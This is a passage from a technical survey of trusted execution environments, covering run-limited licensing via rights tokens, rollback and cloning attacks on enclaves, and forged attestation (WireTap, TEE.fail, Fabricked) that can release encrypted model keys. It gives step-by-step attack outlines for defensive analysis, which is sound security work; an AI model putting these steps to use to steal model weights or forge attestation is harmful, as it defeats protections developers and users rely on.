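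Apple's system could prevent some of what it now only detects if Apple published each release before using it and devices ignored log entries less than, say, two weeks old. Researchers would then have time to raise an alarm, much as dstack's timelock gives the committee's developer two days. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait unless Apple made an exception for them, which a dishonest insider could exploit.

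In CORDE, the user is best placed to object. Shiina and colleagues considered sending each declaration to the user and waiting for an acknowledgment before disclosing anything, but decided against it so that agents could work while users are offline. At AppWorld's rate, a user would also have had to acknowledge more than 18 declarations per task.

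## Permission for a fixed number of runs: rights tokens, rollback and cloned enclaves

Once dstack's contract lists a build, a server running that build can use its keys any number of times. An owner may want to allow only a fixed number of uses, such as 100 runs of a model or ten queries over a set of medical records. A ledger can count permissions reliably, but ensuring that enclaves act on each permission only once is harder, because a host can restart an enclave from an old state or run several copies of it.

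### Digital Rights Tokens

*Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (Kruger and Georg, 2026) describes a prototype for selling single uses of pooled data. People contribute records to a data pool, and an SGX enclave keeps them in sealed storage. A Digital Rights Token is an asset on Solana, a low-fee blockchain, that entitles its holder to run one program once on one pool. It names the pool, links to the program's source code and contains the program's hash. The pool's creator sets the number of tokens for each program and their price, and holders can resell them.

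The enclave already holds the key to the data, so the token controls when it may use that key. An analyst redeems a token like this:

1. The analyst submits the token to the pool's smart contract.
2. The contract burns the token, which permanently destroys it, and publishes an event containing the link to the program and its hash.
3. An oracle, a service that carries information between a blockchain and programs outside it, picks up the event. It fetches the program and forwards it to the enclave with the hash.
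4. The enclave hashes the program itself and stops if the two hashes differ. It also checks that the pool's creator approved this program.
5. The enclave unseals the records, runs the program and sends the result to the analyst over an encrypted channel. The records stay inside.
6. The contract pays the contributors their share of the price.

Any change to the program changes its hash, so a corrected version needs a new kind of token. Kruger and Georg conclude that a program can run on a pool only as many times as there are tokens for it, whatever the operator does.

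The paper presents the system as a proof of concept. It runs on Solana's test network, and the tests used only small datasets and simple programs, such as ones that compute a mean or a median. The paper does not measure performance systematically, but it reports that starting a new enclave for each pool was slow. The system supports only CPU enclaves, which rules out most large models. It also doesn't handle failed runs properly, so an analyst whose program crashes may burn a token without getting a result.

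### What the oracle can do

The prototype has one oracle, which can delay a redemption or drop it after the analyst has burned the token. The burn stays on the blockchain, so an honest oracle could find it later and forward it. Kruger and Georg suggest using several oracles and requiring a minimum number of them to agree, which would also reduce the damage from one that fails.

A dishonest oracle might also invent a redemption. In step 4, the hash that the enclave checks against arrives through the oracle. The list of approved programs stops the oracle from substituting its own program, but the oracle could still submit an approved program when nobody had burned a token. To prevent this, the enclave needs its own evidence of the burn. Kruger and Georg say it should check redemptions against authenticated ledger state, but they don't want to put a full Solana verifier inside it because the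 extra code could contain flaws. They want the enclave to check the smallest sufficient piece of evidence, but they don't specify what that is. They list trust in the oracle among the prototype's limitations, and for now the token limit seems to depend on the oracle's honesty.

iExec, a marketplace for computing, gives the decision to a separate service. Its Secret Management Service holds the secrets that a program needs and checks on-chain authorisation before giving them to an enclave. This is closer to dstack's key service than to the rights tokens, because the enclave can't decrypt anything until the service responds. A service in this position could refuse a second request under the same authorisation, provided that it kept a reliable record of the first. But it couldn't stop an enclave from reusing a secret it had already received, so the owner would still depend on the enclave's program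 to discard the secret after one run.

### Why 100 permissions can become 400 runs

An oracle might forward the same redemption twice, by accident or on purpose. Kruger and Georg require that one redemption authorise at most one run, however many times the oracle forwards it. The enclave therefore has to keep a record of which redemptions it has used, even after a restart.

Sealed storage is the obvious place for this record, but sealing doesn't show whether a file is the latest version. Kruger and Georg say that a deployment should block rollbacks but don't describe how to detect an old file. Their sealing key prevents older versions of the enclave's software from opening the data, but the current version can still open old data. The number of tokens therefore limits the number of redemptions, while the number of runs depends on the enclave's memory.

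Suppose a developer licenses an encrypted model to a company for 100 runs. An enclave on the company's machine holds the decryption key, and a sealed file stores $c$, the number of runs used. Before each run, the enclave checks that $c$ is below 100, adds one and seals the file again.

After run 10, the company copies the sealed file. It uses the remaining 90 runs, and the enclave refuses the next request. The company then stops the enclave, puts the old copy back and restarts. The file is genuine and contains $c = 10$, so the enclave allows another 90 runs. The company can do this as often as it likes, and after $r$ restorations it has had

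$$100 + 90r$$

runs. This is a rollback attack.

Cloning gives a similar result without any old files. The company starts four copies of the enclave on the same machine before the first run, when $c = 0$. All four can open the sealed file because they have the same measurement and run on the same chip. Each then keeps its own count in memory, so together they allow up to $4 \times 100 = 400$ runs. Starting the four copies after run 10 instead would allow up to $10 + 4 \times 90 = 370$ runs in total.

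As in Kaptchuk and colleagues' design, an exact replay would give the company nothing new, but the company can use each extra run of a licensed model to answer a new question.

Repetition also helps an attacker when the program's output is random. Kruger and Georg suggest that pool creators could protect individual records by adding random noise to results inside the enclave. If the noise in each run is independent, averaging $n$ results reduces its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a query counts patients with an illness and the noise is typically about 50 patients. Averaging 100 runs reduces this to 5, and averaging 400 reduces it to 2.5. If a creator issued 100 tokens because an error of 5 gave enough privacy, an attacker who obtained 400 runs would halve that error.

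### Three blockchains open to cloning

Researchers have paid more attention to rollback than to cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 proposals for SGX applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) and found that roughly 20% were insecure against cloning. Some of the insecure proposals were safe against rollback because they used monotonic counters, which can only go up. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a design for confidential blockchains, deals with rollback but leaves cloning for future work.

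Wilde and colleagues surveyed 29 systems in *The Forking Way*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The paper calls both kinds of attack "forking" because each leaves different enclaves with conflicting versions of the same state. A system could then ignore payments it had already accepted, according to *When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability*, an account of the work by CASA, a research centre at Ruhr University Bochum.

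The survey reports new cloning attacks on three systems that were in production or close to it: Phala's older blockchain network, Secret Network and Ten. It also reports one on FastKitten, an academic design that another paper had described as safe from forking by rollback. *Case Studies*, the survey's web page about the three systems, explains the attacks.

In Phala's older network, each smart contract ran in a single enclave, called a worker. Workers regularly sent signals, called heartbeats, to other nodes to show that they were running, but they didn't check whether they were still receiving heartbeats from anyone else. The attack takes four steps:

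1. The operator starts two copies of a worker. Both hold a contract in which a variable is set to False.
2. The operator shuts down the relay program that feeds blocks to the second copy.
3. A transaction changes the variable to True, but only the first copy receives it.
4. A user asks for the value. The operator sends the encrypted question to the second copy, which answers False.

The attack on Secret Network used a second copy of a contract instead of a second enclave. Users encrypted their questions and the hash of the contract's code, but left the contract's address readable. An attacker could deploy a copy of the contract that had not processed the latest transactions, then change the address in a user's question to the copy's address. The code hash still matched, so the enclave answered from the copy's data.

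Ten is a layer-2 chain on Ethereum. Its enclaves each draw a random number, and the one with the lowest number proposes the next batch of transactions. Ethereum rejects batches based on an old block, which protects Ten against rollback. But an operator who runs several clones of an enclave gets several draws and can submit the lowest. Against nine other enclaves, running four clones instead of a single enclave raises the operator's chance of winning from 10% to about 31% (4 in 13).

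None of the three attacks extracts a key. But a host could isolate a copy of a key service, in the same way as Phala's worker, to stop a revocation from reaching it.

### How the developers answered

On 10 July 2024, Wilde and colleagues told the developers of all three systems about the attacks and suggested countermeasures. Ten's developers acknowledged the problem as a potential attack vector. According to *Case Studies*, neither Phala nor Secret Network had acknowledged a vulnerability by the time the paper was written.

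Phala replied publicly nine months after the disclosure, in *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025). It accepted that a clone could return old data but rated the severity as low. Phala says the problem affects only legacy contracts whose developers wrote their own client software and left out a synchronisation check that Phala's development kit runs when a client starts. The company promised to add the block height or a timestamp to every reply so that users can see how old the data is.

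Phala also argues that a random nonce in each question prevents an operator from fooling users with an outdated response, but the isolated clone is still running and can sign a new reply that includes the nonce. The nonce shows that the reply is recent, not that the data in it is, and that data may be weeks old. The synchronisation check is a better defence, although a check made only at start-up could miss a switch to a clone later in the session.

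Phala says that Phala Cloud, its dstack service, is immune because it doesn't synchronise contract state from a blockchain to answer queries. That rules out this attack but not rollback of an application's own data. An application's disk key stays the same when the data changes, so the key also opens an old copy of the disk. An application that stored a run count there would need a separate way to detect an old copy. Phala has since announced that it is moving away from SGX, which its older network used, for reasons unrelated to cloning.

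Wilde and colleagues divide the existing defences into four classes:

| Defence | How it works | Protection it gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless enclaves | The enclave keeps no persistent data | Leaves nothing to roll back | Cloning, if outputs are random |
| Temporary identities | Each running copy has its own identifier | Can prevent cloning | Rollback of saved data |
| A fixed set of clients | Only known, trusted clients use the enclave | Can limit rollback | Cloning, if outputs are random |
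| Serialised state | The enclave's inputs and outputs go through one consistent log | Can prevent both attacks | Cloning, if outputs are random |

Random outputs appear often in the last column because clones can produce several valid results from one input, and the host can then choose among them. The operator of Ten's clones chooses among results this way.

### Spending a ledger entry on each run

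A run licence can use the ledger as its serialised log. For a 100-run licence, the developer puts 100 entries on the ledger, and the company spends one for each run. The ledger prevents anyone from spending an entry twice, but two cloned enclaves could still act on the same spent entry, and one enclave could act on it again after a rollback. Each spent entry therefore has to specify which enclave and input it is for.

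Rights tokens could work this way with a small change. When the company asks for a run, the enclave generates a key pair for that run and keeps the private half $sk_r$ in memory, never saving it. The company then spends entry $t$ in a transaction that contains the public half $pk_r$ and a hash of the input $x$. The enclave applies the rule

$$\text{run on } x \iff (t, pk_r, \mathrm{hash}(x)) \text{ is spent in } S_h \;\wedge\; sk_r \text{ is in memory}$$

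where $S_h$ is a finalised ledger state, and it deletes $sk_r$ as the run begins. A clone has a different key, so the entry is no use to it. After a restart, the enclave has no $sk_r$ at all, so restoring old files doesn't help either. The enclave doesn't even need to keep a count.

This protection adds delay. Posting a transaction on Ethereum and waiting for it to become final takes about 15 minutes, so 100 runs in sequence would involve 25 hours of waiting. The company could save time by spending several entries at once, or the developer could let each entry cover ten runs. Each transaction also incurs a fee, and the model can't run when the company can't reach the blockchain.

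If the machine crashes halfway through a run, the company also loses the entry without getting a result. The developer can't safely replace the entry on request, because a company that had received its result could claim that the run had crashed. Kaptchuk and colleagues' early design avoids this problem because its enclave derives its random numbers from the ledger post, so it can repeat a failed run and produce the same output.

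### Counters in hardware and across machines

A hardware counter is faster. If the processor or another chip has a counter that survives a restart and can't go down, the enclave can write the counter's value into its sealed file. When the enclave restarts, it rejects the file if the value in it is lower than the counter's. For a simple run licence, the counter can replace the sealed count. The enclave increments the counter before each run and stops at 100.

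The enclave has to use the counter before every run. If it checks the counter only at startup, all four clones in the earlier example pass the check and then count separately in memory. An application can therefore be protected against rollback but still vulnerable to cloning.

Early SGX computers had such counters. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues measured them for *ROTE* (2017) and found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds. The memory behind a counter wore out after about a million writes, or less than three days of continuous use at 250 milliseconds each. A licence for 100 runs would never reach that limit. Availability is the larger obstacle. Intel provided the counters through the same platform service as SGX's trusted clock, and it never offered that service on servers.

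Other hardware could provide the same function. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a design for small devices with processors based on the open RISC-V standard. A trusted monitor beneath the enclaves keeps a reference value for each enclave's counter. After a restart, the enclave compares its saved value with the reference value. The monitor also records the newest version of each program it has seen, so the host can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. This doesn't stop two copies of the newest version from running at once, so Keyfort treats cloning as a separate problem.

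A counter in one machine also doesn't track runs on other machines. If the company could move the model's key to a second machine, the counter there would start from zero. The developer can tie the licence to a single machine, but then the unused runs are lost if that machine breaks.

ROTE replaces the hardware counter with a group of enclaves on different machines, which keep one another's counts in memory. Before an enclave acts on a new state, it sends the new count to the group and waits for enough members to confirm it, which takes one or two milliseconds on a local network. After a restart, the enclave gets the latest count from the group and rejects any saved state with an older one.

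Choosing how many members must confirm involves the same tradeoff as choosing how many witnesses must sign a log. With four members and a threshold of three, any three members that answer after a restart include at least two that confirmed the latest count. If one of those two is compromised, the other can still report the count. The service keeps working with one member offline but can't confirm anything with two offline.

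The group can also stop clones by accepting an increment only if it starts from the current value. Suppose two clones both have a count of 10 and each sends a request to increase it from 10 to 11. The first request succeeds. The second fails because the count is already 11, and that clone has to stop.

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023), offers a similar service for cloud applications. Ordinary storage holds the full history, while a small group of enclaves, called endorsers, keeps only the latest position and hash of each record. An application accepts stored data as current if a majority of the endorsers confirm it in signed replies that contain the application's fresh nonce. With three endorsers, the service can lose one and keep working.

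Replacing endorsers requires care because an operator could otherwise start three new ones with no record of the 100 runs already used. Nimble's old endorsers therefore sign their final state and stop accepting changes before new ones take over from that state. If a majority fail at the same time, for instance in a power cut, the service stops rather than continuing with a count that may be wrong. Spreading the machines over several buildings makes this less likely but adds network delay to each run. A ledger on CCF could serve the same purpose, with similar drawbacks.

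### Registering a single instance

Another approach allows only one copy of the enclave to hold the licence at a time. When an enclave starts, it generates a key pair and registers the public key with a trusted registry. The registry rejects any other copy while that registration is active. The registered enclave can then count runs in its own memory without adding a delay to each run.

A registry that tracks only which copy is active doesn't prevent rollback. The company could shut down the registered enclave properly, restore the file from run 10 and register the restarted enclave. So the registry also has to record the run count. The enclave could reserve ten runs at a time to avoid contacting the registry before each one. The registry would deduct all ten immediately, and a restart would forfeit any unused runs.

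The registry also can't distinguish a crashed enclave from one whose host has cut its connection. If it registers a replacement too soon, two copies may run. A lease that expires unless the enclave renews it prevents this, provided the enclave has a reliable clock and stops when the lease runs out. With a ten-minute lease, a replacement may have to wait up to ten minutes.

| Remedy | Does it stop rollback? | Does it stop clones? | Delay | Main risk to availability |
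|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry tied to one run | Yes | Yes | About 15 minutes per run on Ethereum | A crash loses the run |
| Hardware counter | Yes | On one machine, if the enclave increments it before every run | 80 to 250 ms per run on early SGX computers | The licence depends on one machine |
| Replicated counter | Yes | Yes, if it accepts increments only from the current value | 1 to 2 ms per run on a local network | Too many members fail at once |
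| Single registered instance | Only if the registry records the count | Yes | None per run, but up to a full lease after a crash | The registry fails |

For the company's 100 runs, a replicated counter looks like the best choice if the developer, or someone independent of the company, controls enough of the machines. Otherwise, the company could switch off the whole group, claim there was a power cut, and ask for a new group, and the developer would have to decide whether to believe the claim. A public ledger is slower, but the company can't switch it off, so this dispute wouldn't arise.

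### TALOS: moving the only copy

A single registered instance eventually has to move, for example when its machine needs repairs. If the old copy keeps running after the new one starts, the move has created a clone. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) proposes TALOS, a system for moving a running enclave without duplicating it.

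Each machine has a migration service inside its TEE. A trusted organiser certifies these services once, when the machines join, and gives them a reference record of the system calls that each application should make as it restarts. Every migration service keeps a registry that marks whether an application with a given measurement is active. A move then works as follows:

1. The target machine requests the application and presents its certificate. The source machine checks the certificate and confirms that the application is active there.
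2. The application stops and seals its working data. The source's migration service unseals the data, encrypts them under a key that the two services have agreed, and sends them with a fresh nonce.
3. The target decrypts the data and starts the application. It records the application's memory layout and system calls and marks the application as active in its own registry.
4. The target returns a keyed hash of these observations and the nonce.
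5. The source compares the result with what it expects. If they match, it shuts down the original and updates its registry.

Vasileaidis and colleagues added only 30 lines of code to Gramine, the software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX enclaves. That count doesn't include the migration service, which an auditor would also have to read. They report that a move takes about 550 milliseconds from pausing the application to finishing the checks, but their average times for the three phases are 259, 462 and 86 milliseconds, which add up to 807. The pause may be closer to a second, and moving a large amount of data over a network could make it much longer. This hardly matters for the company's licence, because the target only needs the key and the count and can load the encrypted weights from storage.

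The last step is a weak point because the target starts its copy before the source has checked the result, and the host carries the messages between them. If the host discards the target's reply, the source can't determine whether the new copy is running. Resuming the original might then leave two copies running. A system that enforces a run limit should therefore keep the original suspended, even though this might leave no copy running. The host could then make the company lose access to the model but couldn't gain extra runs.

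The registry identifies an application by its measurement, so a machine can't run two copies of the same build even when the licence allows it. The registry also has to survive restarts, so it needs protection against rollback, just like the count it is meant to protect.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists single-instance enforcement among the hardware safeguards against covert large-scale deployment of AI models whose weights are public. TALOS would be a poor fit for that purpose because its registries cover only machines that have joined the system, and anyone who has the weights can run any number of copies on other machines.

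## Forged attestation: WireTap, TEE.fail and Fabricked

The counters and registries that stop a licensee from cloning an enclave rely on genuine quotes, and so does every version of the release rule. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to get a valid quote for software that isn't running. A key service that accepts such a quote releases its keys to an attacker, even if the ledger is accurate and the service has read it correctly.

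Suppose an attacker has stolen the key that one Intel machine uses to certify its quotes, and wants the committee's model:

1. The attacker looks up the approved measurement $m$ in the smart contract, which anyone can read.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker generates a key pair and asks the key service for a nonce.
3. The attacker writes a quote containing $m$ and a hash of the nonce and the new public key $pk_A$, and uses the stolen key to make it look genuine.
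4. The key service applies the release rule. The signatures lead back to Intel's root certificate, $m$ is in the approved set, and the ledger state is real and recent.
5. The service returns $\mathrm{Enc}(pk_A, k)$, and the attacker recovers $k$ outside any enclave.

All four conditions of the rule hold. A timelock wouldn't have helped, because the attacker didn't need to add anything to the approved set. If the service logs its releases, this one looks like another server starting up. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but the developer put those in ordinary cloud storage, assuming they were useless without $k$.

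An attacker needs only one stolen key to forge quotes because of how Intel certifies them. An enclave written by Intel holds a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. The PCK certifies a second key, which signs the quotes. SGX and TDX both depend on the PCK, so anyone who has it can certify their own signing key and forge quotes for either.

### Why encrypted memory gave keys away

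Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The encryption depends on the memory address but not on anything that changes over time, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt the value but can see when it recurs. If an enclave writes either 0 or 1 to an address every second, the observer sees two ciphertexts and can read the whole sequence after learning what one of them stands for.

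Code that signs messages can leak its key this way. It often splits a secret number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table, so an observer who recognises the table's entries can work out the number. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They observed the traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

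The first SGX processors, which Intel made for PCs, resisted this kind of attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, their encryption included a value that changed with every write. The processors also checked memory for tampering and replayed data. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Large models need that much memory, so going back to the old design isn't an option.

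### WireTap, Battering RAM and Secret Network's seed

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX, on 30 September 2025. It targeted Intel servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. The equipment, including a logic analyser to record memory traffic, cost about $1,000, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). SC Media reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

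The researchers examined four blockchain networks that relied on SGX: Phala's older network, Secret Network, Crust and IntegriTEE. In the clearest demonstration, they joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received its consensus seed, the master secret from which the network derives its decryption keys. They advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

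A group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM at about the same time. It worked against AMD SEV-SNP as well as Intel SGX, and its interposer cost less than $50. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can read and write an enclave's memory through an unprotected address, rather than only watch the traffic.

Secret Network's seed had been at risk before. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that two processor flaws, made public on 9 August 2022, could have exposed the seed and with it every private transaction since the current chain, Secret-4, began. Secret Network stopped registering new nodes on 5 October, eight weeks later. Nobody can be sure whether someone had already taken the seed, because copying it leaves no mark on the ledger and a thief who only wanted to read transactions would have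 had no reason to reveal the theft.

### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, some of the same researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which extended the attack to DDR5 memory and Intel TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the later Xeon 6.

Earlier work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The reported time is about 15 minutes in the Ritual employee's post and three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* by Schneier (2025), a writer on computer security. Schneier also notes that the attacker must control the operating system's kernel. This requirement would hinder a burglar but not the machine's owner.

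The Intel machine they attacked had the status UpToDate, the best that Intel's attestation service gives, so all of Intel's patches were in place. With its PCK, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. They then tried the attack on systems that people use:

- In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum inside TDX enclaves, a malicious operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. The Ritual employee's post specifies that the test used a BuilderNet instance that was not in production.
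- In dstack, the forged quotes broke the TDX guarantees for every application that relies on it. The researchers demonstrated this on a tool that hosts programming notebooks and on the front end of a language model.
- In Secret Network, they didn't forge anything. They read a node's private key directly from its enclave's memory traffic and used it to obtain the network's master key.

The two dstack applications also used NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, without extracting a key from a GPU. The CPU's TEE links a GPU's report to a machine, so a forged CPU quote breaks that link. In the committee's design, the attacker wouldn't even need a GPU report, because the approved build performs the GPU check and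 the attacker isn't running that build.

The AMD result was narrower. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the traffic on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used that traffic to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. A key service on AMD hardware could lose its own secrets this way, but they did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, so the result does not show that an attacker can forge those reports.

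### Fabricked

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attacker.

AMD's chips contain a small security processor that sets up SEV-SNP, partly by filling in a table that records which memory pages belong to which virtual machine. The hardware uses this table to keep the host out. The security processor's writes travel to memory over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. The motherboard's firmware configures some of the fabric's routes during start-up and then sends the security processor a request to lock them.

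The security processor never checked that the lock was on, so malicious firmware could leave the routes open. The hypervisor could then divert the security processor's writes so they never reached the table. The set-up appeared to succeed, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there. Diverting the writes also depended on a second fault, in which the fabric applied the routes for external devices before the routes for memory, even when the security processor's request was for memory. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a hardware bug or intended behaviour.

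With control of the table, they demonstrated two attacks:

- They started an altered virtual machine and replaced its stored measurement with that of an approved one. The security processor then signed a report containing the approved measurement. This worked every time.
- They let a genuine virtual machine pass attestation and then switched it into debug mode, which allows the host to read and write its memory. Each try had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 experiments they needed 1.97 tries on average, and the whole attack took an average of 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine can't detect the failed tries or the change.

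The debug attack defeats key release even when the quote is accurate. The key service correctly sends $k$ to an approved server, and the host then reads $k$ from the server's memory. CORDE's prototype ran both the model and the ledger on SEV-SNP, and the provider that CORDE was meant to restrain would normally control the hosts. On vulnerable machines, such a provider could read users' conversations without declaring anything.

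Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor in their own laboratory. They had no suitable motherboards for older generations and avoided rented cloud machines because a mistake could have disabled them. On their project page, *Fabricked*, they assume Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable because AMD lists firmware updates for both. They couldn't check whether Intel's TDX has a similar flaw because Intel doesn't document its equivalent mechanism.

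| Attack | Processors tested | Access needed | Equipment and time | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | About $1,000, under 45 minutes | A key for forging SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, both with DDR4 | Physical | Under $50 | Read and write access to enclave memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the kernel | Under $1,000, 3 or 15 minutes by different accounts | A key for forging SGX and TDX quotes; an application's keys on AMD |
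| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | No special equipment, milliseconds for the debug attack | False measurements in signed reports; access to enclave memory |

### Attacks outside the threat model

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel points to a 2021 document in which it said that its memory encryption doesn't protect against such attacks. The company didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. It suggests a cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode detects altered memory, so it offers little against TEE.fail, which only reads memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments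 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to stop attackers with physical access. Intel's exclusion of these attackers is consistent with its own technical documents. But when a developer installs an encrypted model on a customer's premises, the most likely attacker is the customer, who owns the machine, can open it at any time and has a motive to copy the weights. For that use, the vendors' exclusion removes most of the protection the developer was counting on.

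Data centres run by large cloud companies are better protected. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve several people, any of whom might report it. But guarding the machine that runs the model isn't enough, because an attacker can buy a second-hand server, extract its PCK at home and send forged quotes to a key service anywhere. The service must therefore accept quotes only from chips known to be in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend either a list of approved chips or proof that a machine is in a trusted cloud, and several blockchain projects have begun to adopt such checks.

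### What a patch restores

AMD could fix Fabricked because part of the cause was in firmware. Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the security processor check the lock, or set it itself, before it turns SEV-SNP on. They reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025, AMD assigned it CVE-2025-54510, and it became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear about such flaws before their customers do, in order to install the patch, even though the threat model counts the provider as a possible attacker.

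A patch protects a key service only if the service rejects reports from older firmware. Otherwise a malicious host can keep running the vulnerable version. AMD derives each chip's report-signing key from a secret seed and the firmware version, so updated firmware signs with a new key and the service can tell the versions apart. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts this seed from EPYC Milan, the server generation based on Zen 3. An attacker with the seed can derive the signing key for patched firmware and pose as a fully updated chip.

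New attacks have also kept arriving faster than server owners can install fixes:

- StackWarp, another software attack on AMD, can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. AMD released microcode for it in July and October 2025 and scheduled further updates for April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported.
- In Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), *BREAKFAST*, a hypervisor again interferes with the Infinity Fabric, this time to trick the security processor into writing values that the attacker chooses.
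- AMD's fixes for two more flaws, Mior and Skyfall, carry the date 12 August 2026. But the company plans to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, according to The Hacker News (2026).
- DDRop, disclosed on 14 September 2026, breaks both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with hardware that silently drops writes to memory.

Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine in existing processors, so no patch will remove the weakness from those processors.

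If someone discovers that a PCK has leaked, Intel can revoke its certificate, and key services that check revocation lists will stop accepting quotes from that machine. An owner who wants to put an honest machine back into service can give it a new identity with an SGX factory reset, according to the Ritual employee's post. Under Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Intel has specified but not yet shipped, the operator would sign a statement about that new identity, and quotes under the old one would no longer match.

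Discovering the leak is the harder problem. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that a thief could take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installs it. Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports and how long they take, but had received no reply by November 2025. A cautious buyer would therefore reset a used machine before trusting it, even without signs of an attack.

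Neither a patch nor a revocation recovers a key that the service has already released. If the attacker in the opening example has $k$ and the encrypted weights, the developer can no longer keep that model secret. To protect the next model, the service must stop accepting the forged quotes before it generates a new key. Otherwise it will give the attacker the new key as well.

### Seven nodes and one root key

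How much an attacker gains from one broken machine depends on where the keys are. Suppose a key service runs on seven nodes, and each node has a 5% chance of falling to an attacker during some period, independently of the others. If every node keeps a full copy of the root key, as in dstack's simple duplication, one compromised node is enough. The root key leaks with probability

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.302$$

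or about 30%. Adding nodes makes the service more reliable but gives an attacker more places to steal the key. The Ritual employee's post draws the same distinction: more operators help when the aim is to detect a wrong result, because one honest operator can expose it, but each extra holder of a secret is another way to lose it.

If the nodes instead hold shares and an attacker needs five of the seven, the probability is

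$$\sum_{j=5}^{7} \binom{7}{j}\, 0.05^{j}\, 0.95^{7-j} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 6 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. There are 21 ways to choose five nodes, and the chance that a given five fall and the other two don't is about 2.8 in ten million.

The shares make the service more fragile, because it now needs five working nodes. The last column of this table assumes that each node is also offline 5% of the time, again independently. The third column adds a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all the nodes at once.

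| Nodes needed to recover the key | Chance of a leak if failures are independent | Chance of a leak with a 1% chance of a common flaw | Chance that the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies) | 30% | 31% | 8 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 0.38% | 1.4% | 6 in a million |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 6 in a million | 1.0% | 0.38% |
| 7 | 8 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 30% |

### When every node has the same flaw

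If the chance of a common flaw is $c$, and $P$ is the chance of a leak from independent failures, the total is

$$c + (1 - c)P$$

With a threshold of five, a 1% chance $c$ of a common flaw makes a leak about 1,660 times as likely as it would be without one. Raising the threshold further would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of what remains is $c$. If the whole 5% comes from one flaw that breaks either all seven nodes or none, the key leaks with probability 5% whether the nodes hold full copies or shares.

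Seven Intel TDX machines share a memory encryption design, so treating their failures as independent is optimistic. An attacker still has to exploit a shared flaw on five of them, however. TEE.fail requires an interposer in each machine, which is much harder to arrange if five companies guard them in different cities than if they are all in one building. Fabricked requires control of each machine's host software, which is easy for a cloud company that runs them all. Spreading the nodes over independent operators therefore reduces the effect of a shared flaw, while raising the threshold does very little if a single operator runs every node.

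If the service gives a share to any new node that presents a valid quote, an attacker with one stolen PCK can forge quotes for five new nodes and collect five shares. The key can come from a machine outside the service. A threshold scheme should therefore have a fixed list of members, and existing operators should approve each newcomer by some means other than attestation.

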